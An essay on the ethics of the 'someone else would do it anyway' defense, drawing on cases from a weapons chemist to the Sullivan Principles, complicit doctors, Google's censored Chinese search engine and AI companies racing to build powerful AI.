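The philosopher Marion Hourdequin thinks Johnson underrates what people can achieve by going first. Hedberg (2018), in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, quotes her example of a politician who supports environmental laws but lives a lavish, polluting life, which makes people wonder whether the politician means it. Hourdequin also thinks that restraint can encourage other people to cooperate by showing them that someone else is willing.

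Hedberg turns this into an argument from integrity. Johnson and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, another philosopher who denies that individuals must reduce their own emissions, accept that individuals must work for a political solution. Hedberg argues that people committed to that solution should make their private lives consistent with it. He makes an exception for those who already do all that anyone could reasonably ask, and he doesn't object to Al Gore flying around the country to give talks about climate change.

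Johnson partly agreed. In *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011), he accepted that people should make limited cuts to help their organising, but not cuts as deep as solving the problem would require from everyone.

Going first is more likely to work in the assurance game than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, Britain and France may both be selling only because neither trusts the other to stop. Suppose Britain stops for a year to show that it is serious, and loses 1 by doing so. If France follows, each country gains 2 a year for as long as neither sells. Even if there is only a 10% chance that France will follow, stopping is worthwhile if the resulting agreement would last more than five years. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, France would keep selling and have the market to itself, unless it expected Britain to start selling again.

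Hourdequin's point is a problem for George. If he works on nerve gas and also speaks at peace meetings, his audience may well doubt him, as Glover noticed. But people also tend to believe someone who argues against his own interests, as a chemist does when he calls for a ban that would put him out of work. Most of the others at the meeting have no such stake in the ban.

### Why contributors owe more than bystanders

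Johnson bases the duty to organise on the common good, which is everyone's concern, so his argument doesn't explain why the herders should do more than a passer-by. Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, accepts this argument but adds another that applies only to people who contribute to the problem.

1. If the pasture dies, the herders have suffered a harm and not just a misfortune, because human action killed it.
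2. The harm is "essentially aggregative", which means that none of the acts behind it would have caused it without the others.
3. People have a duty not to harm others, but this duty can't forbid every contribution to such harms. These herders live off their sheep. One who took hers away would lose her income and probably wouldn't save the pasture.
4. The duty not to harm others also requires reasonable precautions. People who put on a firework display, for example, have to take steps to protect the crowd.
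5. Trying to arrange an agreement makes it less likely that the pasture will die, and costs a herder much less than giving up her sheep. So it is a reasonable precaution.

Each herder must therefore try to arrange an agreement, as part of her duty not to harm people. The passer-by has no sheep on the pasture and so doesn't need to take precautions against overgrazing it. Even someone who thinks nobody has a duty to promote the common good could accept this argument, because it relies only on the duty not to do harm.

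Kahn adds that a herder who has reduced her flock still contributes to the harm with her remaining sheep, so she still owes the effort to reach an agreement that binds everyone. By the same reasoning, George can't claim that working slowly is enough.

The comparison with fireworks is the argument's weak point, because a fence protects the crowd even if nobody else builds one, while one herder's speech at a village meeting may achieve nothing. Kahn admits that the duty may lapse if the other herders are too apathetic. She also cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued that a small chance of making a large difference can be as good a reason to act as the certainty of making a small one. For example, someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of tipping the decision on a treaty that would save 1,000 people saves one person on average.

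Kahn doesn't blame the herders as a group, because they have no organisation and no shared goal. The philosopher Elizabeth Cripps disagrees with this approach, arguing in her thesis, *Individuals, society and the world*, that people can be collectively responsible, in a weak sense, for the predictable result of their combined acts. They then have a collective duty to end the harm, from which individual duties follow for each of them. For climate change, Cripps thinks the collective duty is to set up a global institution to deal with it. Her book *Climate change and the moral agent* also bases the case for collective action on people's shared interests and their ability to help others together.

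Her account suits Britain and France better than it suits a crowd of strangers. Each country knows who the other seller is and can easily predict what will happen if both sell. It would be strange for them to say that nobody is responsible for the dictator's missiles because the two countries never met to discuss them.

### Acts that are harmful on their own

Johnson restricts his argument to acts that are harmless on their own, such as grazing one sheep. It may therefore seem not to apply to most people who use the replaceability defense, because their acts, such as building a missile, do harm on their own.

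Johnson explains the restriction by answering the objection that his argument would also excuse murder. A murderer can't stop other people from murdering, just as a herder can't stop others from grazing. He replies that every murder has a victim, whom the murderer can spare by holding back.

In a harder case, a crowd throws pebbles onto a pile on top of an innocent man. No single pebble hurts him, but the pile will crush him. A dictator pays for every pebble thrown, so if one person drops hers, somebody else will probably throw it. Johnson still thinks it is wrong to throw one, mainly because the ordinary moral rule against helping to kill the innocent is already an agreement that covers the case. By contrast, when a pasture first becomes crowded, nobody has yet agreed on how many sheep are too many. He doesn't think the dictator's money excuses anyone, but he sympathises with people who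 can't feed their families without it.

George is much more like a poor man in that crowd than like a herder. By Johnson's reasoning, he deserves some sympathy if he takes the job, but he can't claim, as the herder can, that he is free to carry on until there is an agreement.

The duty to work for an agreement doesn't depend on having that freedom. If George's work is wrong, he should stop, and campaigning can't take the place of stopping. A man who aims fireworks at a crowd doesn't make up for it by calling for stricter firework laws. If the replaceability defense succeeds and George may stay, Kahn's argument applies to him, because he contributes to a harm that he can't prevent by leaving but that an agreement might. Kahn doesn't require the individual acts to be innocent. She says that even if every act of hunting is wrong, hunters who wipe out a species do a further harm together. Because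 nerve gas is worse than an overgrazed pasture, George owes more effort than a herder does.

An agreement is less likely in George's case, though. Kahn expects the herders to cooperate partly because they will lose their own livelihoods if the pasture dies, but nobody in George's laboratory expects to be harmed by the gas. People whose work harms others rather than themselves have less reason to agree to stop, so outsiders may have to pressure them.

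### The Sullivan Principles

American companies in apartheid South Africa came under that kind of pressure. Apartheid was a system of laws that the white minority used to segregate the Black majority and deny them political rights. In 1971 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors and called on the company to leave South Africa, but it refused. In 1977 he published a code of conduct for American firms that stayed, and 12 companies signed it.

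The original code, in Quellen zur Geschichte der Menschenrechte's *The Sullivan Principles* (1977), had six principles. The companies promised to desegregate their eating, comfort and work facilities, employ people fairly, and give equal pay for equal work. They also promised to train Black workers for better jobs, promote more of them to management, and improve their lives outside work, but they did not promise to oppose apartheid itself.

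Sullivan hired a consulting firm, Arthur D. Little, to rate the companies. *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* (Huber 1984), a critical report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes a 55-page questionnaire and fees of up to $7,000 a year. The executive in charge of the ratings admitted he was "comparing apples and potatoes".

The ratings could also make a company look better than it was. In the 1981 report, 95% of the companies that responded had desegregated their facilities. But Schmidt (1982) points out in *One Step--in the Wrong Direction* that Black and white employees rarely did the same jobs, so they rarely worked in the same areas anyway. Whites held 97% of the management posts. The companies that had signed employed only 0.7% of South Africa's Black workers, so even perfect compliance would have left out almost all of them.

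In 1981 Sullivan asked Congress to make his voluntary code compulsory, with penalties. Solarz (1983), a congressman who sponsored a bill to do this, gave two reasons in a letter to a colleague: many firms hadn't signed, and many that had weren't doing what they had promised. In 1981, more than 200 of the roughly 350 American companies in South Africa had stayed out of the code.

If the companies that signed were keeping their promises, they stood to gain from a law that put the same costs on their American competitors, but several opposed it. According to Huber, a Ford executive called the proposal "a bureaucratic monstrosity", and General Motors said the code was more impressive because it was voluntary. A Mobil manager who chaired the group of executives that helped run the code called the legislation punitive.

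Their one reasonable complaint was that the proposals would also have banned new investment by American firms. General Motors said it could not stay competitive without investing, and European and Japanese companies would have been free to expand in its place. But this is an argument against the investment ban or for a wider law, not against compulsory fair employment. Sullivan (1985) addressed the complaint in a letter to Congress, proposing that foreign companies doing business in both the United States and South Africa should have to follow the same principles or their equivalent.

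By then Sullivan had also made the code more political. Under the November 1984 version, companies were to "support the ending of all apartheid laws" and influence other companies to follow the same standards. Multinational Monitor's *The Slippery Sullivan Principles* (1985) reports that a group of companies helped draft the new commitment and that the signatories adopted it unanimously that December. An executive who worked on it said the political atmosphere had probably made it easier to accept. It was the companies' first promise to work against the system as a whole, seven years after the code began.

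In 1985 Sullivan said he would call on all American companies to leave South Africa if it did not abolish apartheid within two years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles*. The next year Congress passed an anti-apartheid law over President Reagan's veto. The law prohibited American companies from practising segregation anywhere in the world, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles*.

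Apartheid was still in force when the deadline passed. In June 1987 Sullivan told the companies to leave within nine months and asked for an American embargo, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa* reports. He wanted Congress to consider action against any country that took the American companies' place. A council of 104 chief executives rejected his call for a general withdrawal. Its co-chairman, the head of Mobil, said they would have to "carry out the Sullivan Principles without Sullivan".

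Sullivan announced an exit condition in advance and then acted on it, which few people in this position do. In 1984 the companies promised to support the end of apartheid laws, but the text they adopted didn't say what they would do if the laws remained.

### What the code achieved

The evidence of good effects is mostly local. By the end of 1986, the companies that followed the code had given $200 million to community projects, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US pullouts hurt anti-apartheid groups*. The article also describes Black anti-apartheid groups facing a financial crisis as their American donors left. *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (2023), a history of the code, draws on interviews with former workers and trade unionists. Pat Horn, who taught factory workers to read, recalled that employees of American multinationals and of companies that had signed seemed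 better off than those of South African firms. Her account supports a lesser-evil defense, because South African owners were the most likely to take over if the Americans left.

Other people who knew the factories disagreed. The union leader Emma Mashinini saw little difference between American and South African employers and called the code "just good cosmetics for the outside world". A union president said that companies used it to keep unions out by telling workers that the integrated canteens proved there was no discrimination. Desmond Tutu, then head of the South African Council of Churches, told Schmidt that Black people did not want apartheid to be "made more comfortable".

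The code also had uses the companies hadn't planned. Unions could hold foreign firms to their public promises and ask unions abroad to put pressure on head offices. The 1977 text did not mention unions, partly because businesses objected, but later versions supported the right of Black workers to join them. Sullivan told Christianity Today in 1985 that South Africa's problem was a lack of freedom, which his principles could not solve by themselves.

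If the duty was only to be a better employer than whoever would have replaced them, some of the companies probably met it. They did much worse at working for rules that bound everyone. Several opposed a compulsory code while it could still have covered the firms that hadn't signed, and they accepted a duty to oppose apartheid laws only when people at home were demanding that they leave.

### How much effort is enough?

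Johnson calls the duty to organise an imperfect one, Immanuel Kant's term for a duty that doesn't specify how much a person must do. Kahn weighs how serious and likely the harm is against how burdensome the effort would be and how likely it is to succeed. She thinks people with young children or very little money may owe less.

In *On Individual and Shared Obligations*, Gunnar Björnsson attributes a similar standard to the typical activist. People deserve some blame if they do nothing although they know about the problem, are especially well placed to help without much sacrifice, and aren't already busy with something equally important. The title of Maltais (2013), *Radically Non-Ideal Climate Politics and the Obligation to at Least Vote Green*, states a minimum that almost anyone in a democracy can meet.

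George is well placed to campaign for a ban on chemical weapons research, because he understands the weapons better than most voters do. Suppose a ban would prevent 5,000 units of harm a year, and that he raises the chance of one by one in a thousand by writing to politicians and joining a scientists' campaign. His efforts would then prevent 5 units a year on average. By holding the job he prevents 10 at most, so a few evenings of letters could do half as much good as a whole year of keeping his rival out.

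These numbers are invented. George may have a good reason to keep his letters private, because the rival gets his post if the laboratory sacks him for campaigning. He can still vote and support a campaign quietly. But once a ban has a real chance of passing, the good he does by staying may be too small to justify his silence.

A large company owes much more than a person with small children to look after. It probably employs lobbyists already, so we can compare its efforts for an agreement with what those lobbyists do when it badly wants a law. If it sends its chief executive to argue for a tax cut and a junior manager to support an arms treaty, it isn't trying very hard to get the treaty. It also shouldn't pay a trade association to fight the treaty on its behalf.

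Effort is hard to measure from outside, and people tend to measure what they can count. The Mobil manager complained that the Sullivan ratings gave credit for new classrooms but not for finding qualified teachers. A company that publishes how many meetings it has held about a treaty may be making the same mistake. A record of which clauses the company supported, and whether it kept supporting them after they became expensive, would be more useful.

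### Conditional commitments

Someone who can't get an agreement yet can still promise publicly to stop if certain others do. In both games, making this promise is in his interest. He still gets 1 if the others carry on, because he can carry on too, and he gets 3 if they stop. So someone who says he would gladly stop if his rivals did, but refuses to promise it, should explain why.

The wording of the duty matters. Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, describes two hikers who find a third trapped under a tree that they can only lift together. If each thinks "I must help if the other helps", both may wait for the other to start, or both may walk away without breaking that rule. She argues that the hikers should first ask what they can do together, and then each do their part. Most people would also expect a willing hiker to persuade a reluctant one.

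Britain and France would have the same problem if each promised to stop selling once the other had stopped. Neither would ever stop. It would be better for each to say, "We will stop on 1 January if you have made the same promise by then." Once both have said it, both conditions are met and both have to stop.

That may be enough in the assurance game if they trust each other, but in the prisoner's dilemma each could still gain by cheating. To discourage this, each could leave a deposit worth 2 with a neutral bank and lose it if they kept selling after the other had stopped. Continuing alone would then be worth 2 instead of 4, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game.

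A company that promises to stop if its rivals stop should name the rivals that would take its sales. If it promises to stop only when every other seller does, it has promised almost nothing. If there are 20 other sellers, each with an independent 90% chance of stopping, the chance that they all stop is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An American carmaker in South Africa could instead have promised to leave if its two or three largest competitors also left. That would have given campaigners a short list of companies to persuade and tested the carmaker's claim that rivals would take its place.

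A promise to stop harmful work under certain conditions doesn't justify continuing it in the meantime. If it is wrong for someone to sell missiles, it is still wrong after he promises to stop once his rivals meet his terms. The promise helps only people who already have a defense for their work, by making it easier to reach a point where nobody needs such a defense.

### Rules that suit the people who propose them

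Critics often suspect that companies lobby for rules to hurt their competitors, and the Sullivan code gave them some reason to. Huber reports that giant multinationals got better grades, while some companies spent more than $100,000 on their own paperwork. A spokesman for Simplicity Pattern, which had a very small operation in South Africa, said taking part wasn't worth the cost. The company was one of 30 that left the code or lost their place in it in 1983.

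Self-interest can't be a decisive objection, because in both games a good agreement is in every seller's interest. The problem is a rule that binds one seller more tightly than another. If Britain writes a treaty that its own factories can evade and French ones can't, then in a prisoner's dilemma Britain continues alone with a payoff of 4, France gets 0, and the dictator still gets his missiles.

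Critics should look at how the rule works, not only at who proposed it. A rule that makes the largest seller cut its sales the most is hard to explain as that seller's trick. A rule that requires expensive paperwork from every firm but doesn't reduce anyone's sales is much more suspicious. If the company proposing the rule says it cares only about the harm, it should be willing to accept simpler reporting for small firms, as long as they face the same limits.

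It also matters who writes and enforces the rule. A spokesman for a South African car workers' union told Schmidt that workers had "no say" in the Sullivan code, and that desegregated canteens weren't important to them. In a 1979 report that Sullivan commissioned, Black workers put family life, freedom of movement and citizenship among their highest priorities. Lawmakers need companies' knowledge of their own business, but the people harmed are more likely to notice when a rule leaves most of the harm in place.

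## What must the actor disclose?

The companies that signed the Sullivan code had to fill in a long questionnaire about their factories, but most people who use the replaceability defense just say that someone else would do the work, and others have little way to check. George's critics may know that the laboratory exists, but not who else wanted his job, how fast he works, or whether his rival is still waiting. George knows most of this, and he keeps his salary and his good name if people believe him.

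This is the main reason for a duty to disclose. A bare claim from someone who gains by it tells a listener very little. Suppose that 30% of arms companies really do keep out a worse seller. All of them say so, but so do 80% of the others. When a company makes the claim, the chance that it is true is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 35%

which is only five points higher than before the company spoke. Now suppose that companies have to support the claim with sales records and the names of likely rivals. If all the honest companies can do this but only 10% of the others can, the chance that a supported claim is true is

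0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 81%

If honest companies can easily publish such records, people will start to doubt companies that don't. People should be slower to doubt someone who has another reason for silence. George could go to prison for publishing weapons research, just as Rotblat risked arrest if he explained why he was leaving.

Disclosure also matters when nobody doubts the actor. MacAskill thought the world's poorest people would ask Sophie to take her petrochemical job if they knew all the facts. Someone who relies on what the victims would say should be willing to tell them the facts and listen to their answer.

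### What to tell, and whom

| What the actor discloses | Who most needs it | What George could tell them |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison with the replacement | A regulator, and the public in outline | Who else wanted the job, and what he does differently |
| The harm done | The people at risk | What the gas does and how to treat someone who has breathed it |
| The exit conditions | The public in outline, and an independent person in full | That he will leave if no keen chemist wants the post |
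| Doubts inside the organisation | A regulator or other overseer | That two colleagues think the research has no defensive use |

The people at risk have the strongest claim to know about the harm, because they may be able to avoid it, treat it or sue over it. Telling a regulator isn't enough if the regulator keeps the information from them.

Other facts are better kept to a smaller group. George's rival has done nothing yet, so it would be unfair to name him in a newspaper as the man who would make nerve gas faster. If an organisation published every doubt with its author's name, its staff would soon stop expressing them. Publishing an exact exit condition can also help the people whose demands it was meant to limit. If a company announces that it will leave a country when the government makes a tenth demand, the government may stop at nine. That is a good result if the company only wanted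 to prevent the tenth, but a bad one if it hoped to prevent the first nine too.

### Sidgwick's secret

Some consequentialists think it may be better if few people know when the defense works. Their argument comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whose main passages on the subject appear in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*. Sidgwick thought that people with unusual circumstances, intellect or character might be right to make exceptions to ordinary moral rules. But if they did so openly, others would copy them badly, and people who needed the rules would become less likely to follow them. A utilitarian therefore has to consider who will hear about what he does. Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do something and recommend it privately when it would be wrong to advocate it openly, and that with perfect secrecy it may even be right to do what it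 would be wrong to recommend to anyone. He knew that most people reject this and thought it useful that they do, so he held that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

Glover applied the idea to the no-difference argument in the last section of his paper. He considered the objection that his view would be disastrous if everyone adopted it, since most people don't reason subtly and tend to favour themselves, so that elections, for example, might collapse. Glover replied that if turnout fell, intelligent utilitarians would notice that their votes mattered again. He also thought the critics underrated the public. He had seen an anti-litter poster on which each falling scrap of paper said it would make no difference by itself, and people who knew no philosophy understood the joke.

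His main reply was that a moral view can consistently require its holders to practise it in secret. Too much secrecy would do harm by spreading deception, but he expected few cases to call for it. He concluded that when the no-difference argument succeeds, people should sometimes not publicise the fact. He added that he was following Sidgwick by hiding this conclusion at the end of the article.

George's example could cause more harm than his work prevents. He prevents 10 units of harm a year by keeping out his rival. If his example persuades one other chemist to take a post that would have stayed empty, and that chemist does 90 units of harm a year, it would take nine people in George's position to offset it.

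But secrecy is a poor remedy, because the people most likely to misuse the argument already know it. Blair used it in public. Few people know how much has to be true before the argument justifies the work, and they won't learn this if they only hear it from people who use it carelessly. If George explained that he had checked on his rival and chosen the safer project, a chemist with no rival would find it harder to borrow his justification.

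The Pomona handout also quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who gives a more attractive example of Sidgwick's idea. Singer says that if telling people they must make great sacrifices for strangers would lead to less help for the poor, we should ask them for less than we think they owe. People have good reason to be more suspicious of George, because he would be keeping quiet about an exemption for himself, while someone following Singer's advice would be keeping quiet about a duty in order to help the poor.

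### Could the actor say it openly?

Sidgwick held that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. Bernard Williams called this view "Government House utilitarianism", comparing its followers to colonial governors who don't trust the people they rule with the real rules. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, and they think consequentialism does imply his view.

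Brad Hooker disagrees. He thinks that right and wrong depend on the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. In *Publicity in morality*, he defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for public acceptance. John Rawls, the philosopher now most associated with this requirement, traced it back through Kurt Baier to Kant. Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, begins with parents who simplify and conceal facts when they deal with young children. This seems acceptable because it helps the children grow up able to cope with the world. That reason doesn't apply to keeping adults ignorant of why a chemist thinks he may endanger them.

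A strict consequentialist can consistently answer that George's work may be right regardless of what he could say in public. But if George believes that he should deceive people whenever doing so leads to better results, they have little reason to believe him when he tells them that his rival is worse.

The publicity requirement applies to the principle, so it doesn't oblige the actor to reveal every fact. A police chief can publicly defend using informers without naming one. Similarly, George can say openly that a chemist may take a weapons job to slow the work down, without telling his director that he is doing so. A company would find it much harder to announce that it may sell arms whenever a rival might, and that it needn't find out whether the rival would.

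### When telling would stop the good work

Schindler could have stated his principle to almost anyone except the SS, who would have stopped him, but he couldn't state it publicly because the SS would have heard. According to *The Tortured Patient* (Lepora and Millum, 2011), his workers were glad that he held his position and asked him to keep it. The people his munitions might have killed had no chance to give their opinion, but he could hardly have consulted them without ending the rescue.

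Someone in his position can still make up for the lack of publicity in several ways, such as keeping a private record. The record is most useful if he writes it at the time and can't change it later. Moltke's letters to his wife are convincing partly because he wrote them as events happened, whereas Lösener explained himself only after the war.

Unlike a diary, a trusted overseer can also catch a mistake while there is still time to correct it. The overseer needs to see the evidence, have nothing to gain from the work, and have some power to object. If he has to keep quiet whatever he finds, he shares the secret but can't get mistakes corrected.

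The actor can also promise to disclose everything later. He should choose the date or event in advance, since he may otherwise keep putting it off. Later disclosure is a poor substitute when people could have protected themselves by knowing sooner.

### Doctors and tortured prisoners

Lepora and the bioethicist Joseph Millum discuss doctors whom torturers ask for help. Professional codes forbid doctors to take any part in torture, but also tell them to act in their patients' interests. If a state is going to cut off a prisoner's hand as punishment, for example, he is better off with a surgeon and an anaesthetic than with an untrained official. Lepora and Millum argue that a doctor may sometimes be right to become complicit, and that she should weigh the consequences, the prisoner's wishes and how complicit she would be.

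A doctor who treats a tortured prisoner has to talk to him before anyone else. Suppose interrogators have beaten a man so badly that he may die without treatment, but they will probably torture him again if he recovers. Lepora and Millum think only he can decide whether he wants to live through that, so the doctor has to ask him. To decide, he needs her honest opinion of his chances and of what will happen if he recovers.

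A doctor who cooperates with torturers should tell them as little as possible. In one of Lepora and Millum's cases, a doctor has to write a certificate of fitness for a prisoner with a heart problem, knowing that the interrogators will use it to adjust the torture. If she refuses, they may kill him by accident, and he tells her that he wants to stay alive. She should write about the risk of death and leave out anything else that would help the interrogators, such as what he is afraid of. Lepora and Millum also compare two psychologists, one of whom records that a prisoner has an anxiety disorder while the other records that he is terrified of spiders. Both reports are accurate, but the interrogators could use the second to torture him by putting insects in his cell.

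The doctor should also secretly collect evidence of the torture and give it to investigators as soon as she can. Doctors forced to help torturers have often been among the first to give international tribunals essential information. The World Medical Association's *Statement on the Responsibility of Physicians in the Documentation and Denunciation* (2003, last revised 2020) supports a duty to report torture to national or international authorities, but it also warns doctors to consider the patient's consent and avoid endangering prisoners. A report that identifies a prisoner could get him killed, so the doctor may have to leave out his name or wait until he is free.

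Records matter because outsiders often have little else to go on. In *Neglect of Medical Evidence of Torture in Guantánamo Bay*, Iacopino and Xenakis (2011) studied the files of nine detainees. They found that US military doctors and mental health staff had concealed or failed to document evidence of deliberate harm, as the journal's editors put it in *Medical Complicity in Torture at Guantánamo Bay* (2011). The detainees' lawyers had asked for help, so these cases may not be typical. But a doctor who said she had stayed to protect the prisoners would struggle to prove it if she had left their injuries out of the files.

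Lepora and Millum propose an international "ethical ombudsman" to whom doctors could report in confidence that they had been complicit in torture, and why. The ombudsman would help separate doctors who deserve support from those who took part willingly. Lepora and Millum would keep the complete ban in the professional codes, because it condemns torture clearly and gives doctors a rule to cite when they refuse, but they would judge individual doctors case by case.

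A strict public rule with quiet exceptions looks a lot like Sidgwick's proposal. But Lepora and Millum published the exceptions, with their reasons, in a bioethics journal that anyone can read, so only the individual doctor's report stays secret.

### Google's censored search engine

Google could speak much more freely than a prison doctor when it opened Google.cn, a censored search engine in China, in January 2006. It had offered a Chinese version of its ordinary site, Google.com, from outside the country since 2000, but that version was slow and often unreachable. In *Google in China*, a post on the company's blog, McLaughlin (2006) admitted that filtering "clearly compromises our mission" but argued that failing to offer search to a fifth of the world's people would compromise it far more.

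In *Testimony of Google Inc*, Schrage (2006) gave Congress the lesser-evil version of the replaceability defense. If Google stayed out of China, users there would have to rely on search engines that might care less about access to information. He named Baidu, whose market share had grown from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005. A congressman asked why the American companies didn't all refuse together. According to the transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives, Schrage replied that their local competitor would then tell the Chinese government, "that is great because we will."

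This was more than most companies disclose, but outsiders soon found gaps. The blogger John Gruber (2006) complained that McLaughlin had made the poor service sound like a technical problem, when Chinese authorities were blocking the site. Two weeks later Schrage told Congress that the main cause appeared to be filtering by Chinese internet providers.

Google promised to tell users whenever it removed results. Search Engine Watch tried a search for the Tiananmen Square massacre and found the notice at the bottom of the page. The notice disclosed the removal to the right people, since a user who sees it knows there is something to look for elsewhere. But the technology site CNET found, and Search Engine Watch also reported, that Google frequently removed results without any notice. CNET also found that Google filtered some subjects that Microsoft and Yahoo didn't, including teenage pregnancy,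 homosexuality, beer and jokes.

Schrage estimated that filtering would affect fewer than 2% of searches in China. People can use that estimate to judge some of the harm, but they can't compare it with the harm from Baidu's filtering, because he gave no figure for Baidu. The estimate also gives a search for the weather the same weight as a search for a political prisoner.

Nart Villeneuve, a researcher at the University of Toronto, made the comparison. His *Google.cn Filtering* (2006) found that when Google.cn opened, it left out the whole of BBC News and Human Rights Watch, much as Chinese search engines did. His larger study two years later was more favorable to Google. According to the blog China in the News (2008), Google censored 15.2% of the sites he tested, Microsoft 15.7%, Yahoo 20.8% and Baidu 26.4%. Google also told users about the censorship most clearly. So its claim to be better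 than Baidu was probably true by then, though it was hardly better than Microsoft.

Villeneuve found 313 sites that at least one of the four search engines had censored, but only eight that all four censored every time. Forbes (2008) reported that Microsoft's search engine censored Chinese Wikipedia entries that even Baidu showed. Given these differences, the government can't have been giving all the companies the same complete list. Each company was making choices of its own that "the law requires it" didn't explain. A published list of removed sites would have let people ask about those choices.

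Google also had effects that are harder to measure. Wong (2008), in *Testimony of Nicole Wong*, told the Senate that Baidu and other leading search engines in China had copied Google's removal notices. If so, Google had made the search engines that would replace it less bad. That weakens the case for staying, but any company that justifies its work as the lesser evil should welcome this effect.

Wong also said that Google had spent more than 18 months in talks with other companies, human rights groups, investors and academics about shared principles and ways to show that companies kept them. Later that year, the talks led to the Global Network Initiative, whose founders included Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Researchers in Toronto then planned to check whether the companies followed their own principles, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech giants to be rated on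 human rights*. Shared rules make it easier for a company to be honest, because admitting to censorship doesn't make it look worse than a rival that hides it. But Baidu, the competitor Schrage had warned about, didn't join.

### Leaving China, and Dragonfly

Google never published a clear exit condition. In 2006 Schrage said that it would watch for new laws and restrictions on its services and would "not hesitate to reconsider". In October 2007 China temporarily blocked YouTube, which Google owned, and Google stayed. In March 2010 it stopped censoring and sent its Chinese users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. Google (2010) cited the blocking of YouTube and other websites, as well as a cyberattack from China and break-ins to the email accounts of human rights activists. These were good reasons, but nobody outside the company could have worked out from Schrage's statement which restriction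 would make it leave.

It handled the exit itself well. It set up a web page, updated daily, that showed which of its services people in China could reach. It also protected its Chinese employees by disclosing that executives in the United States had made the decision and saying that nobody should hold the employees responsible.

Baidu's share of the market rose from 64% to 70% in the next quarter, according to the Associated Press's *Google's China answer page inaccessible* (2010). This fits Schrage's prediction that users would turn to a local rival. Leaving also made disclosure easier for Google. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sly Google wields the knife in Chinese Internet censorship tussle* describes how, in 2012, Google began warning users in China which search terms would produce an error. The government kept its list of banned terms secret, so the warnings were a form of disclosure,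 although Google's announcement avoided the word "censorship".

In spring 2017 Google began work on another censored search engine for China, called Dragonfly. The public learned of it in August 2018 from a news site. People working on the project said that it would automatically block searches for terms such as "human rights" and "Nobel Prize", according to The Intercept's *Google Executive Declines to Say If China Censors Its Citizens* (2018). Google refused to answer questions from journalists and human rights groups. In *Questions for Google on China Censorship* (2018), the reporter, Gallagher, asked whether Google would publish the list of banned sites and searches outside China, and whether its Chinese partner could add terms without Google's approval. If the partner could, Google might not have known how much it was censoring.

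Companies usually keep unfinished products secret. Google hadn't announced Google.cn before it was ready, but it had spent more than a year discussing that decision with human rights groups and others. The Intercept's *Google CEO Tells Senators That Censored Chinese Search Engine Could Provide "Broad Benefits"* (2018) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told six senators in 2018 that a censored search engine could bring "broad benefits" but refused to answer their list of questions. Google, which later abandoned the project, could have kept it confidential and made no claims for it. Once Pichai offered the benefits as a reason, he owed the senators some evidence.

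Microsoft stayed in China after its representative said at the 2006 hearing that the benefits of American companies' presence far outweighed the disadvantages. *Missing Links* (Knockel, Kato and Dirks, 2023) tested that kind of claim by comparing Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with Baidu. Baidu had more censorship rules, but Bing's rules on political subjects were broader and affected more results. A Chinese user looking for political information would probably have found less of it on Bing than on Baidu.

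## What do AI companies and their staff owe when they use the defense?

When Google defended its censored search engine, it could name Baidu as its likely replacement and quote Baidu's market share. AI companies have to make a harder prediction, because the systems in question don't exist yet. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading companies, both say that such systems could be extremely dangerous, for example if they helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped human control. Both are trying to build them anyway, partly because they expect others to do so.

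Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the argument most openly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". In 2023, OpenAI said it did not think it was "possible or desirable" for society to stop building AI permanently.

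Like George, Amodei defends his work as the lesser evil, but he also hopes to make his rivals less harmful. He argues that Anthropic would publish safety methods for others to copy, and that its reputation for care would attract good staff, which would push other companies to become more careful. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for the company in the lead.

### Would the race go on without them?

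Critics reply that none of this is inevitable. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that new technologies develop where the money is, and that regulation changes where the money is. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can stop AI, but not to the claim that one company can't stop it alone, because a law would bind the other companies too. To justify carrying on for now, a company needs to claim only that it can't stop AI alone. To oppose a general halt, it needs to claim that nobody can, and Amodei's word "infeasible" is closer to that claim.

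The weaker claim has better evidence, though much of it comes from the companies. In June 2026, according to EM360Tech (2026), Anthropic said that competitors might match its most capable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without adequate safeguards. If so, competitors could replace Anthropic, but only after a delay. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. By that standard, a delay of six to twelve months would have some value, so Anthropic can't say that stopping would make no difference. Anthropic answers that a company that stops also loses the ability to do safety research, which would make the extra time less useful.

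The other complaint is that the companies helped to start the race they now treat as a given. Amodei and his co-founders came from OpenAI, and setting up a rival gave OpenAI another reason to hurry. Karpf points out that Anthropic is now winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". So when Anthropic cites the speed of its rivals, it is citing something it has partly caused. Its position is somewhat like that of Cohen's kidnapper, though only somewhat, since Google and OpenAI were building AI before Anthropic existed.

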